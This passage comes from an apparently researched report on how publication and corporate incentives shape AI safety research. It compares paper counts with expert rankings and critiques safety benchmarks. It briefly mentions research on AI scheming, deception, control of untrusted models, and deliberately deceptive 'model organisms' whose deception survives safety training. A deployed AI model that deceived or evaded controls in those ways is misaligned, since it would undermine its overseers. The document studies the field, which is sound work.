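A broader definition of safety would change the result more. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sorted papers from many of the same conferences and counted robustness and explainability in general as safety. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 papers in both datasets that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. The first stage of Silva and Oduro's own sorting had classed only 27% of these as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. The 6.4% therefore covers research on the most capable systems, not all work that might be called AI safety.

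### What the papers study

Of the 2,182 safety papers, 761 (35%) were about interpretability, 422 (19%) about red-teaming and 398 (18%) about alignment training. Eleven were dangerous-capability evaluations, two were about control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it were working against its developers), and one was about biological risk.

The mix of topics changed as the field grew. Interpretability and closely related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, although the number of these papers rose about twentyfold. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and act, fell from 18% to 0.6%, but the count rose slightly, from six papers to seven or eight. Its share fell because other topics grew much faster, particularly attacks on chat models and ways of constraining those models.

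This pattern could reflect a selection effect among newcomers. A simpler explanation is that companies released powerful chatbots and people may just have studied them. We would need data on individual authors to distinguish the two, and Silva and Oduro did not report any.

The safety papers vary less in their evidence than in their topics. About 94% used automated metrics, which are scores a program can calculate, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. About 1% studied people, 0.8% drew on deployed systems and 0.4% on audits. Among ethics papers, 69% used automated metrics, roughly 10% studied people, and roughly 5% drew on deployed systems and 5% on audits. The doctoral student's study of how a developer's safeguards hold up over several updates would draw on a deployed system, as fewer than 20 safety papers did in six years.

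Researchers' preferences and training may explain part of this. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), based on a survey and interviews with researchers in AI safety and ethics, reports that technical researchers both did and wanted to do less research with human participants than colleagues who study AI's social side. But people may come to prefer the methods their field rewards, so these findings don't rule out an effect of assessment.

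### What the experts asked for

Many organisations publish research agendas, but few rank the items. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to do so by dividing technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and inviting 515 researchers to rate them, mainly people who had written key papers in those areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 researchers responded.

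Respondents chose the categories they knew about, then said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, on a scale from 1 to 5. One was that solving the area's main problems, and putting the solutions into practice, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. O'Brien and colleagues called this importance. The other statement, which measured tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. They then multiplied the averages:

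promise = average importance × average tractability

O'Brien and colleagues ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both questions. Forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow came first, with 21.25 out of a possible 25. By their count, six of the top ten areas were about improving evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Theories of why neural networks learn so well came at the bottom.

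The table pairs topics from the conference count with the closest areas in the survey. The matches are approximate because the two teams drew up their lists separately.

| Topic at the conferences | Safety papers, 2020–25 | Closest survey areas, with rank out of 76 (number of people rating importance) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (34.9%) | Validating and applying interpretability methods, 13th (8); interpretability foundations, 55th (8); feature and circuit analysis, 60th (7) |
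| Red-teaming | 422 (19.3%) | Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections, 51st (4) |
| Alignment training | 398 (18.2%) | Adversarial training for more robust alignment, 42nd (5); reinforcement learning from AI feedback, 69th (10) |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check) | 113 (5.2%) | Debate between models, 32nd (10); recursive reward modelling, 63rd (9) |
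| Agent foundations | 37 (1.7%) | Decision theory, 53rd (10); embedded agency, 59th (11) |
| Multi-agent safety | 19 (0.9%) | Multi-agent metrics and evaluations, 7th (7); multi-agent security, 8th (7) |
| Monitoring | 18 (0.8%) | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents, 4th (9) |
| Scheming and deception | 14 (0.6%) | Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion, 3rd (4) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 (0.5%) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations, 2nd (3); cyber evaluations, 5th (4) |
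| Control | 2 (0.1%) | Control mechanisms for untrusted models, 15th (4) |

The ten conferences accepted 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations in six years. In the survey, evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities scored 4.67 for importance and 4.33 for tractability, giving them a promise score of 20.2, the second highest. Cyber evaluations scored 4.5 and 4.25, and their promise score of 19.1 ranked fifth. Feature and circuit analysis, which tries to identify the parts of a model responsible for particular behaviours, scored 3.43 and 3.17. Its promise score was about half as high, at 10.9, yet it belongs to a topic with 69 times as many papers as dangerous-capability evaluations.

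However, only three people rated weapons evaluations, which came second. If one of them had strongly disagreed with both statements, weapons evaluations would have dropped out of the top 40. The evidence that experts favor evaluation in general is stronger. Sixteen people rated work on detecting hidden capabilities, which came sixth, and at least 14 rated evaluation methods, which came 14th. Raters agreed unusually closely on both.

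The interpretability row is harder to read because Silva and Oduro count several kinds of work under one heading, while experts ranked them separately. Experts ranked checking whether interpretability methods work 13th, far above developing the underlying theory or analysing circuits, and they disagreed about circuit analysis more than about almost anything else. If many of the 761 papers test existing methods, the mismatch is smaller than it looks.

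The count has no category for the survey's top-ranked area, forecasting what larger models will be able to do. A conference paper on this would probably have been counted as general machine learning, so the count cannot show whether researchers are neglecting it.

### How far the mismatch can be trusted

Respondents rated only the categories they chose, so the ranking compares ratings from different people. Specialists may have rated their own subjects generously, and O'Brien and colleagues could not check this because the survey was anonymous. But this bias should have raised the ratings of interpretability topics as much as any others, and circuit analysis still ranked 60th.

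Almost none of the experts had to make decisions about AI themselves. Of the 43 who described their background, about half were academics, one worked mainly for a government and three called themselves policymakers or the equivalent. The ranking therefore mostly reflects researchers' opinions of what would reduce harm, and a regulator might have ranked the topics differently.

Because each conference paper was assigned one main topic, the count misses some dangerous-capability evaluations. A paper that looks inside a model for signs of deception might be counted as interpretability, and one that measures whether a model can write malware might be counted as red-teaming. The true number of these evaluations could easily be two or three times the count. But even ten times the count would be only 5% of safety papers, so misclassification is unlikely to explain their scarcity in the main tracks.

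The choice of venues matters much more. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, as well as the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers often publish new tests of what models can do. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue of the field's output, lists 34 papers under capability evaluations, 13 under evaluations of autonomy and 6 under weapons of mass destruction. This one-year catalogue has several times as many relevant papers as six years of main conference tracks.

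Those numbers are rough. The catalogue's compilers say in its introduction that they spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects. A reader commented on LessWrong that one entry gave invented titles for three real links. The compilers may also define each topic differently from Silva and Oduro. Still, such errors would have to be very common to erase the difference.

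Companies and governments also test models without writing conference papers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes capability evaluations as "almost ubiquitous", though with very uneven rigour. Some results are unsuitable for publication, because a detailed account of how a model helped someone plan a biological attack could help the next attacker. O'Brien and colleagues knew that companies, nonprofits and government institutes were doing this work and still judged it underfunded. They were concerned with the total amount of work, wherever it appeared, so a shortage of conference papers is poor evidence for or against their judgment.

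The number of papers on a topic is also a bad measure of effort. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task, or a harmless substitute for it, with and without a model's help. Such a study can take many participants and months of work, and may produce one paper. A field that spent equal amounts on uplift studies and circuit analysis could easily publish far more papers on circuits.

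A topic can also rank low even if its past papers were worthwhile. The tractability question was about the effect of an extra $10 million, so a topic can score badly because plenty of people already work on it. An expert could think, without contradiction, that most of the 761 interpretability papers were worth writing and that the next grant should go to something else.

The survey's $10 million and two-year limits lower the scores of slow work, which makes it harder to use the ranking to test whether research assessment squeezes out such work. Securing access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, and ranked 44th. On importance alone, it would have tied for third, understanding how language models reason would have moved from 12th to joint first, and evaluations of deception and of weapons-related capabilities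 would have stayed in the top six. The case for evaluations therefore doesn't depend on the time limit, but the ranking probably understates the need for long projects.

Even if a mismatch survived all these objections, we would not know what caused it. Academics may lack access to the strongest models, or the money and security clearance to test them for weapons-related knowledge. They may also find interpretability more interesting. Assessment incentives could add to these reasons, especially if some topics are easier to turn into conference papers than others. The two datasets suggest that someone who reads only the main conferences will see very little of the work these experts considered most urgent.

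### Newer lists of what is needed

Models have become much more capable since the survey closed, so the priorities could have changed. The 2026 Singapore agenda suggests that evaluating dangerous capabilities is still a priority. Its contributors write that improving these evaluations "may be critical on the timescale of several months". They also consider research on AI's effects on society greatly under-emphasised.

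But the agenda does not rank its priorities, and it also calls for better defences against jailbreaks and more work on interpretability. It supports the claim that evaluations are needed, but not the claim that researchers publish too much on the popular topics.

The agenda and the conference papers differ more clearly in their methods. The agenda's priorities include real-world trials of how chatbots affect mental health, measurements of how often children suffer image-based abuse, and uplift studies for biological and chemical weapons. These all require evidence about people or systems in use, which is nearly absent from the safety papers in the main tracks.

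Some of what the contributors want is action rather than research. They note that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that the main obstacle to stopping AI-generated child abuse images is getting companies to adopt common standards. More papers, even on decision-relevant topics, would not help much with that.

A survey of security specialists had similar results. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society which areas mattered most. A national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage came first for importance, followed by sharing information about threats and incidents. A library of trusted tools and guidance came first for cost-effectiveness, followed by specifications for high-quality red-teaming.

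The last of these concerns red-teaming, the second most common topic at the conferences. Researchers have written hundreds of papers on breaking models, but these practitioners wanted an agreed standard for red-teaming well. A standard takes negotiation and upkeep and is hard to present as a novel result. The recommendation would also benefit a company that sells red-teaming and employs three of the authors. They disclose this, and RAND, the research organisation that employs several of the others, had independent reviewers look for bias.

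Experts are less united about dangerous capabilities than the 2025 ranking suggests. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study (a survey in several rounds) in which 272 experts judged how severe different risks were. Dangerous capabilities and misalignment were among the risks they disagreed about more, perhaps because there is no historical record to base estimates on. The survey did not cover how easy each risk would be to reduce, so it cannot replace the 2025 ranking by promise, but it does suggest that three other raters might have scored weapons evaluations differently.

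### A different standard of need

Silva and Oduro argue that safety research neglects the harms AI already causes to people, above all Black people. Publishing more weapons evaluations would not address this complaint. In their view, the field's definition of safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. They trace that definition to a long history of treating white, Western people as the standard for humanity.

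They found that only 11% of safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and that the share barely changed as the field grew. Eight safety papers mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset, and none names Black communities. Race was not a substantial theme in any of the 91 safety papers on testing for harmful or untrustworthy outputs, even though that topic's definition includes biased outputs.

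Silva and Oduro acknowledge that they produced some of this pattern by classifying most research on social bias as ethics. They therefore also looked at the wording of papers, regardless of class. Of 254 papers focused on race, three described the harm in the language of safety. Some of the others found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, worked badly for speakers of African American English, but still presented the problem as one of ethics.

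A defender of the narrower definition could call this a sensible division of labour. Research on racial harm does get published, about two-thirds of ethics papers appear at the same general conferences as safety papers, and a field devoted to preventing catastrophes doesn't have to study everything. This argument is weaker for harms that safety measures themselves cause, because the people who design a filter are best placed to fix it.

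It also assumes that the two fields learn from each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers, half from ethics conferences and half from safety. Their safety collection includes preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, so it covers some of what Silva and Oduro left out. A language model scored how far each paper dealt with the other field's ideas, and the two researchers checked a sample of the scores. They concluded that 95% of the papers did not seriously engage with the other field. Methods that involve the people affected by a system were almost entirely missing from the safety papers, which suggests that such methods are rare outside the main conference tracks too.

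O'Brien and colleagues' ranking does not show how much these harms matter. Their original list of 105 areas included 20 on fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, among them methods for auditing AI systems. Too few respondents chose to assess these 20 areas for any of them to be ranked, so their absence from the top ten does not indicate how experts in those subjects would have rated them.

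## What makes some AI safety work easier to publish from a university?

AI safety work is easier to publish from a university if reviewers can quickly see what is new about it and compare its results using a score. It also helps if the researchers can finish between two conference deadlines, without a company's cooperation or human participants. Each of these advantages is plausible, and academics describe most of them in interviews. But the evidence is interviews, surveys and counts of published papers, which don't isolate the effect of assessment, and some of the most detailed data suggest the opposite.

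### Showing that something is new

Conference reviewers ask what a paper adds to earlier work. Researchers can answer by pointing to a new algorithm or theorem, but not to months spent getting a known method to work in a hospital, even if that was all the hospital needed.

For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 researchers in 2025, most of them academics in richer countries. Their field builds AI systems with charities, hospitals and public agencies, for groups such as homeless people and subsistence farmers. These researchers submit to many of the same conferences as AI safety researchers, though the fields are separate. One recalled that when no venue accepted such work, the only option was to "smuggle it in" by writing a paper about a method and presenting the field work as an application. Reviewers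 gave the application little weight, so much of the effort went into improvements to the method that were not very useful. One of the study's authors had added trivial theorems about how hard a problem was to compute, because traditionally minded reviewers expected them.

In both cases the field work still happened, but the need to publish changed how the researchers presented it and how much time they had left for it. Interviewees also said that people drop such projects for topics that are easier to publish. The study cannot show how common this is, because the team recruited people who had already published in the field.

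The "smuggling" story is partly out of date. Several AI conferences now have special tracks for social impact, where reviewers increasingly accept that a useful system may not be very novel. Publishing was also only one of many obstacles, as partner organisations often lacked money, data or staff. Field work can also overlook what people on the ground need. When one interviewee's team proposed using AI for wildlife conservation, a senior official loved the idea, but the rangers wanted better shoes and guns.

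### Attack papers and defence papers

Incentives are easier to measure in AI security, because many of its papers either attack a system or try to defend one. Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the field rewards attacks more than defenses.

Part of the argument is that attacks on a chatbot's safeguards are easier to demonstrate than defences. One working example proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, but a single counterexample refutes a claim that they will stop every attack of a certain kind. A defence also has to leave the chatbot useful, fast and affordable. Meanwhile, trying an old attack on a new model can produce a new result.

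Researchers demonstrating an attack can also choose conditions that favour it. In federated learning, for example, many devices train a shared model by sending updates instead of their data, and an attacker may try to reconstruct the data from an update. These attacks often work best when each update comes from a single training example, but a defence that worked only in that situation would not be convincing.

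Zhang classified the works cited in 16 review papers on AI security and privacy by main contribution, looking for an imbalance between attack and defence research. After excluding duplicates, surveys, benchmarks and datasets, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper. The ratio varied widely between venues.

| Where the papers appeared | Attack papers per defence paper |
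|---|---|
| All security venues | 2.10 (189 to 90) |
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 3.00 |
| All AI venues | 1.12 (332 to 297) |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 4.64 |
| ECCV (computer vision) | 17.00 |

In the figures for NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, papers lean slightly toward defence, even though publishing at these conferences counts heavily in hiring. Career pressure therefore doesn't seem to simply produce attacks. Perhaps machine learning reviewers like a new method with a better score, which a defence can provide, while security reviewers prefer a surprising break. Incentives could then encourage defences at machine learning conferences and attacks at security venues.

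However, all these ratios depend heavily on which reviews Zhang collected. One review, about attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker cannot see, cites 172 attacks and 5 defences. Another, about defences that come with mathematical guarantees, cites 162 defences and 19 attacks. With duplicates included, the 16 reviews together cite 1.40 attacks per defence. Removing the first review lowers the ratio to 1.10, and removing the second instead raises it to 1.92. These two reviews may also explain some of the differences between venues, since many of the attacks were probably on image classifiers, a natural subject for a vision conference, while mathematical guarantees suit ICML or NeurIPS. The lean toward defence at the main machine learning conferences is therefore a good reason to doubt the simple story, but weak evidence for the opposite one.

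Zhang has no data on rejected papers, so the count of published papers also can't show whether attacks or defences are easier to publish. If researchers submitted three attack papers for every defence paper and a conference accepted equal numbers of each, a defence paper would have been three times as likely to be accepted.

Some of the imbalance probably has nothing to do with assessment. Companies have little reason to publish the defences they use, and attacks can cost less to research than defences. Researchers can extract a neural network from a chip by measuring the chip's physical emissions with off-the-shelf equipment, but preventing this may require redesigning the chip, which is much harder for a university laboratory.

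One objection Zhang considers is that a field has to learn how systems fail before it can protect them, so a surplus of attacks may be healthy. Zhang replies that the gap widened between 2017 and 2022, when a maturing field should have been moving on to repairs. This reply is fair for older problems, such as small changes to an image that fool a classifier. It is less convincing for chatbots and agents, because developers keep releasing systems with unfamiliar weaknesses.

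The other objection is that good defences already exist, but organisations don't adopt them because they slow systems down or cost too much. More papers would do little to change that. Zhang partly agrees and wants the field to support engineering and maintenance as well as defence papers.

The doctoral student's long study of safeguards would test defences that somebody else built, so it might not offer reviewers a surprising way to break them or a new method.

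### Scores that reviewers can compare

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Assessors can quickly judge work that uses one, even without deep expertise in it, because they can compare scores. This may help explain why about 94% of safety papers at the main conferences use automated metrics, though direct evidence that reviewers favour them is lacking.

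A number that is easy to compare can still measure the wrong thing. In 2024 the main worry was that a higher safety score often just meant a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gathered the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability. They combined these into one capabilities score per model, using the weighting that captured the most variation between models, and compared it with each safety benchmark:

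capabilities correlation = rank correlation, across models, of capabilities score and safety score

Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked general capability closely. MT-Bench, which tests how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, had a 79% correlation with general capability. A correlation of 100% would mean that the benchmark and capability scores ranked the models in the same order. The correlation was negative for three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, between −28% and −43%, so more capable models tended to be easier to jailbreak.

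The team's clearest example concerns calibration. A model is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, on which lower is better:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement term

The refinement term shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, while another is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a refinement term of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, and the second has 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. The second model's Brier score is five times better only because it gets more answers right. Ren and colleagues found that chat models' Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

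A researcher could therefore publish an improved safety score just by switching to a larger model. Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as progress on safety "safetywashing". They suggest that public relations and grant applications encourage it, but their measurements were of benchmarks and didn't test people's motives.

Most of the models tested in the earlier study are now obsolete, and later studies have found a wider set of problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to one another. But tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and of whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones, measured something distinct.

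One popular bias test, BBQ, shows how the confusion arises. In one question, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score treats both mistakes the same way. Models' rankings on BBQ matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement may mean only that a concept like bias has many parts.

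A headline score can also reward a program that makes no judgment at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that take actions using software tools. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' behaviour and labels each as safe or unsafe. About 52.7% are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record, giving a recall of 1, and would be right 52.7% of the time, giving a precision of 0.527. R-Judge's headline score, F1, combines the two:

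F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

Even a valid benchmark score may leave out what a decision-maker needs. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Of these, 81% tested only for known risks with predefined triggers, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of responses that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms.

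Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how often users make such requests. Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 0.05% of requests concerned self-harm and 5.9% concerned sexual content. The formula gives roughly 1 answered request per 100,000 for self-harm and 900 per 100,000 for sexual content. A regulator would still have to decide how to weigh one dangerous answer about self-harm against hundreds of explicit stories.

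Evaluation specialists know about these weaknesses. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the subject, cites a European Commission review that lists misaligned incentives among nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking. The review's judgment about the cause is informed opinion, not a measurement of how much the need to publish contributes.

### Projects that finish in time

One interviewee told Majumdar and colleagues that a doctoral student in AI can see peers publish three papers a year, while a student on a social impact project may spend months on engineering with no clear route to a paper. The team thinks fast conference schedules make this worse in AI than in journal-based fields.

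Stopping early can also produce a false result. In their audit of agent benchmarks, Wang and colleagues at first had data on seven models. Those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed to be worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the team drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. The early result looked like an interesting trade-off, and a researcher with a deadline that week might have submitted it in good faith.

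### Models that universities cannot reach

Training one of the most advanced models in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Transformer article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Testing finished models costs far less. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of chip time, or one high-end chip running for six weeks. Wang and colleagues, five independent researchers, tested up to 22 models through online access.

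Academics can easily attack, score and compare models that companies have released. They will struggle to study how a decision made during training affects the largest models, or to examine the internals of a model that its developer keeps private. A doctoral student could run much of a long study through public access, but only the developer could tell her which safeguards changed in each update.

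David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models. Access to these models also varies within companies, and some employees reported having little more than academics do. This obstacle would remain even if hiring committees stopped counting papers. Research assessment could make it worse if reviewers dismiss results from smaller models, but the article contains no evidence on whether they do.

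### Studies of people

Researchers usually need human participants to find out whether a chatbot makes people dependent on it or helps them do something dangerous. *Studying People to Study AI* reports a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 71% of them academics, and interviews with 17. Survey respondents rated how much various barriers had affected their research with human participants, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

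| Barrier | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Ethics approval | 1.0 |
| Effect on publications | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.93 |

The career-related reasons are in the last two rows, which suggests that fear for their careers is not the main thing keeping researchers away from human studies. But career concerns may also explain some of the answers in the first row, since someone who puts papers first could honestly say they lacked time. The sample also probably leans toward people who value such work, since the team recruited mainly from attendees of a conference on safe and ethical AI.

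Ethics approval bothered technical researchers more (1.6) than researchers who study AI's social side (0.67), who do more research that needs ethics approval and may be used to the paperwork. Money was a bigger problem for both groups. One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a human-subjects study that would have cost about $300,000. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, though these are two people's figures for very different kinds of project.

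Some junior researchers had supervisors who opposed human studies or saw little value in them. One student planned to make a PhD look like ordinary AI research and "shoehorn in" the parts that seemed important, much as the social impact researcher had slipped field work into a methods paper. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would dismiss her as doing "woman" research. An average of 0.93 is compatible with this kind of pressure having determined the course of a few careers.

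Interviewees also had doubts about human studies that were unrelated to careers. They criticised existing trials for poor controls and pointed out that companies may update a model faster than researchers can test it on people, so a reviewer may be right to reject such a study.

### The case for peer review

Some people think AI safety needs more academic publishing. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writing papers forces researchers to replace high-level ideas with concrete problems and solutions. Universities also provide mentors, and outsiders use academic standing to tell knowledge from quackery.

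One commenter objected that academics would pick quick subproblems and never reach the core difficulties. The reply was that some of this would happen, but a field that could barely measure its progress would still be better off. Another commenter pointed out that most progress in reverse-engineering neural networks had come from outside universities. That is fair for one topic, but academics had already produced SHAP and LIME, two well-known methods for explaining a model's predictions. The two sides mostly disagreed about whether anyone could yet state the important problems precisely enough for a paper.

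*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, another forum post, estimates that academics in neighbouring areas contribute safety work of at least the same order of magnitude as the effective altruism movement's. The post gives its particular numbers with little confidence, and the estimate depends on how much neighbouring work counts as safety.

Outside scrutiny is a stronger argument. Many safety researchers now publish on preprint servers and forums, where friends and colleagues are often their readers. Transformer reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods because they ignore academic venues. It also describes a paper that compares research on AI scheming to ape-language studies from 50 years ago, in which researchers read too much into what they saw. A reviewer from outside the group is more likely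 to ask whether a result has a more mundane explanation.

Transformer adds that peer review and long training help scientists earn public trust. It cites a Pew survey in which most American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest, though the survey doesn't isolate the effect of peer review. Still, an official who has to defend a rule against a company's lawyers would probably rather cite a peer-reviewed study than a forum post.

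Peer review often falls short. Overworked reviewers sometimes hand papers to ChatGPT, a practice that ICML has condemned. Zhang also cites a 2025 review of attempts to determine whether a particular text was in a chatbot's training data, which found that many papers reporting success had used weak or flawed tests. That review appeared at a peer-reviewed conference, so academic publishing did expose the problem, but only after the flawed results had circulated and a regulator could have relied on them.

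## What do AI companies reward, and what do they hold back?

AI companies mainly reward safety researchers for work the company can use to improve a product, decide on a release, protect its reputation or satisfy a regulator. Papers count for less than at a university. Companies also hold back some of what their researchers find, sometimes to avoid helping attackers and sometimes, according to former staff, to avoid bad publicity. The evidence consists of counts of published papers, an economic model and insiders' accounts. None of it compares researchers working under different company rules, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one incentive.

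### How a company judges its safety researchers

Suppose the doctoral student takes a job with the developer whose safeguards she wanted to study. She can now find out which safeguards changed in each update. Her manager would probably value the study if it helped engineers decide what to fix or executives decide whether a new model was ready. The study could also help the company if a regulator asked for proof that the safeguards worked. She might publish a paper from it too, but her manager can judge the work without one.

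Gross and Bergstrom's model suggests that a manager who can see how hard someone works has less reason to penalise a failed project. A company could therefore suit risky projects better than a university, provided it wants the answer. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure and that there was still room for research with no commercial use. He suspects that staying insulated is harder now.

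An open letter from October 2026 gives some idea of what safety jobs at AI companies involve. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe the work they did before OpenAI dismissed them. This included helping write the company's safety strategy, running a programme of safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use) and investigating a security incident. The letter mentions only two publications, a report that Wang co-wrote as an intern and a position paper that the three began before they joined. However, they were writing to OpenAI's safety committees, and might have listed more papers in a job application.

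Papers still help companies attract recruits. Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules in 2025, and researchers at Zeki, which tracks where AI specialists work, told Fortune (2026) that the change may have made the company less appealing to research-minded staff. But 60% of the people who left DeepMind in the year before the article went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which also have commercial secrets to protect. Pay may explain those moves better than a wish to publish, and it also draws people away from ambitious independent work.

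### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is the most detailed study of what companies publish on safety, though its data are now historical. It covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, all of them technical research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked there. The study assigned each paper to a single category.

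Delaney and colleagues also asked why a company would want each kind of research. They considered how the research would affect the company's reputation, and whether it would help the company comply with regulation or make better products. The table's last column summarizes their assessment.

| Area | Papers | Main reasons for or against, from a company's point of view |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (using people's judgements to train models) | 31 (39%) | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
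| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 (24%) | Impresses technical recruits; may help with rules on explaining decisions, or hasten them |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 (13%) | Opens up high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Regulators increasingly ask for them, but failing one looks bad |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 (4%) | Preventing it could make systems less useful |
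| Honesty of AI systems | 3 (4%) | Makes products more reliable |
| Safety by design (alternatives to current methods that might be safer from the start) | 2 (3%) | Slow, speculative and no help to current products |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 (3%) | Helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms (models deliberately built to misbehave, for study) | 1 (1%) | Could alarm the public and bring regulation or lawsuits |
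| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Hard to say whose system caused a failure |
| Control | 0 | Little publicity value, but no strong reason against |

The largest category also has the clearest commercial payoff. Researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots much better at doing what users ask. Even within this category, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods that already worked over speculative ones, such as having two models debate in front of a human judge.

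The incentives can also discourage a company from doing research whose results could be used against it. If a company builds a deceptive model and finds that standard safety training doesn't remove the deception, regulators gain evidence for stricter rules. If an accident follows, a court may also be more likely to find the company negligent because it knew of the danger. A university researcher who got the same result would have a good paper and face neither risk.

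The match between incentives and paper counts is only suggestive, because Delaney and colleagues already had the counts when they assessed the incentives, and it is easy to find reasons for a pattern one has already seen. They also left out the values of staff and founders, which may explain a lot. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so that category's 24% may reflect one company's history more than companies in general.

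Usefulness also has a limit as an incentive, because a company may not be able to charge for all the benefit of making its model safer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a developer that supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. An agency's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / (k + (n + 1)^ρ)^β

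Here n is the amount of safety training data the developer collects and k is the amount the agency adds. The exponent ρ discounts the developer's data, which is less specific to the agency's business, and β sets how quickly more data reduces accidents. With perfect training the cost would be a, and b measures how much imperfect training adds to it.

The developer chooses n before negotiating its fees, so its customers can keep part of the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra safety training costs the developer $1.2 million and saves ten customers $200,000 each. The training is worth doing because it saves $2 million in total, but if bargaining gives the developer only half the savings, it receives $1 million and loses money. It will therefore tend to do too little training. The travel agencies in Tsoy's model instead spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's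 profits, because each hopes to gain an advantage over its rivals.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as bad legal advice from a chatbot, not catastrophes. It also concerns safety spending in general, so applying it to research is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one for research whose main product is a safer AI model.

### How the 2024 predictions turned out

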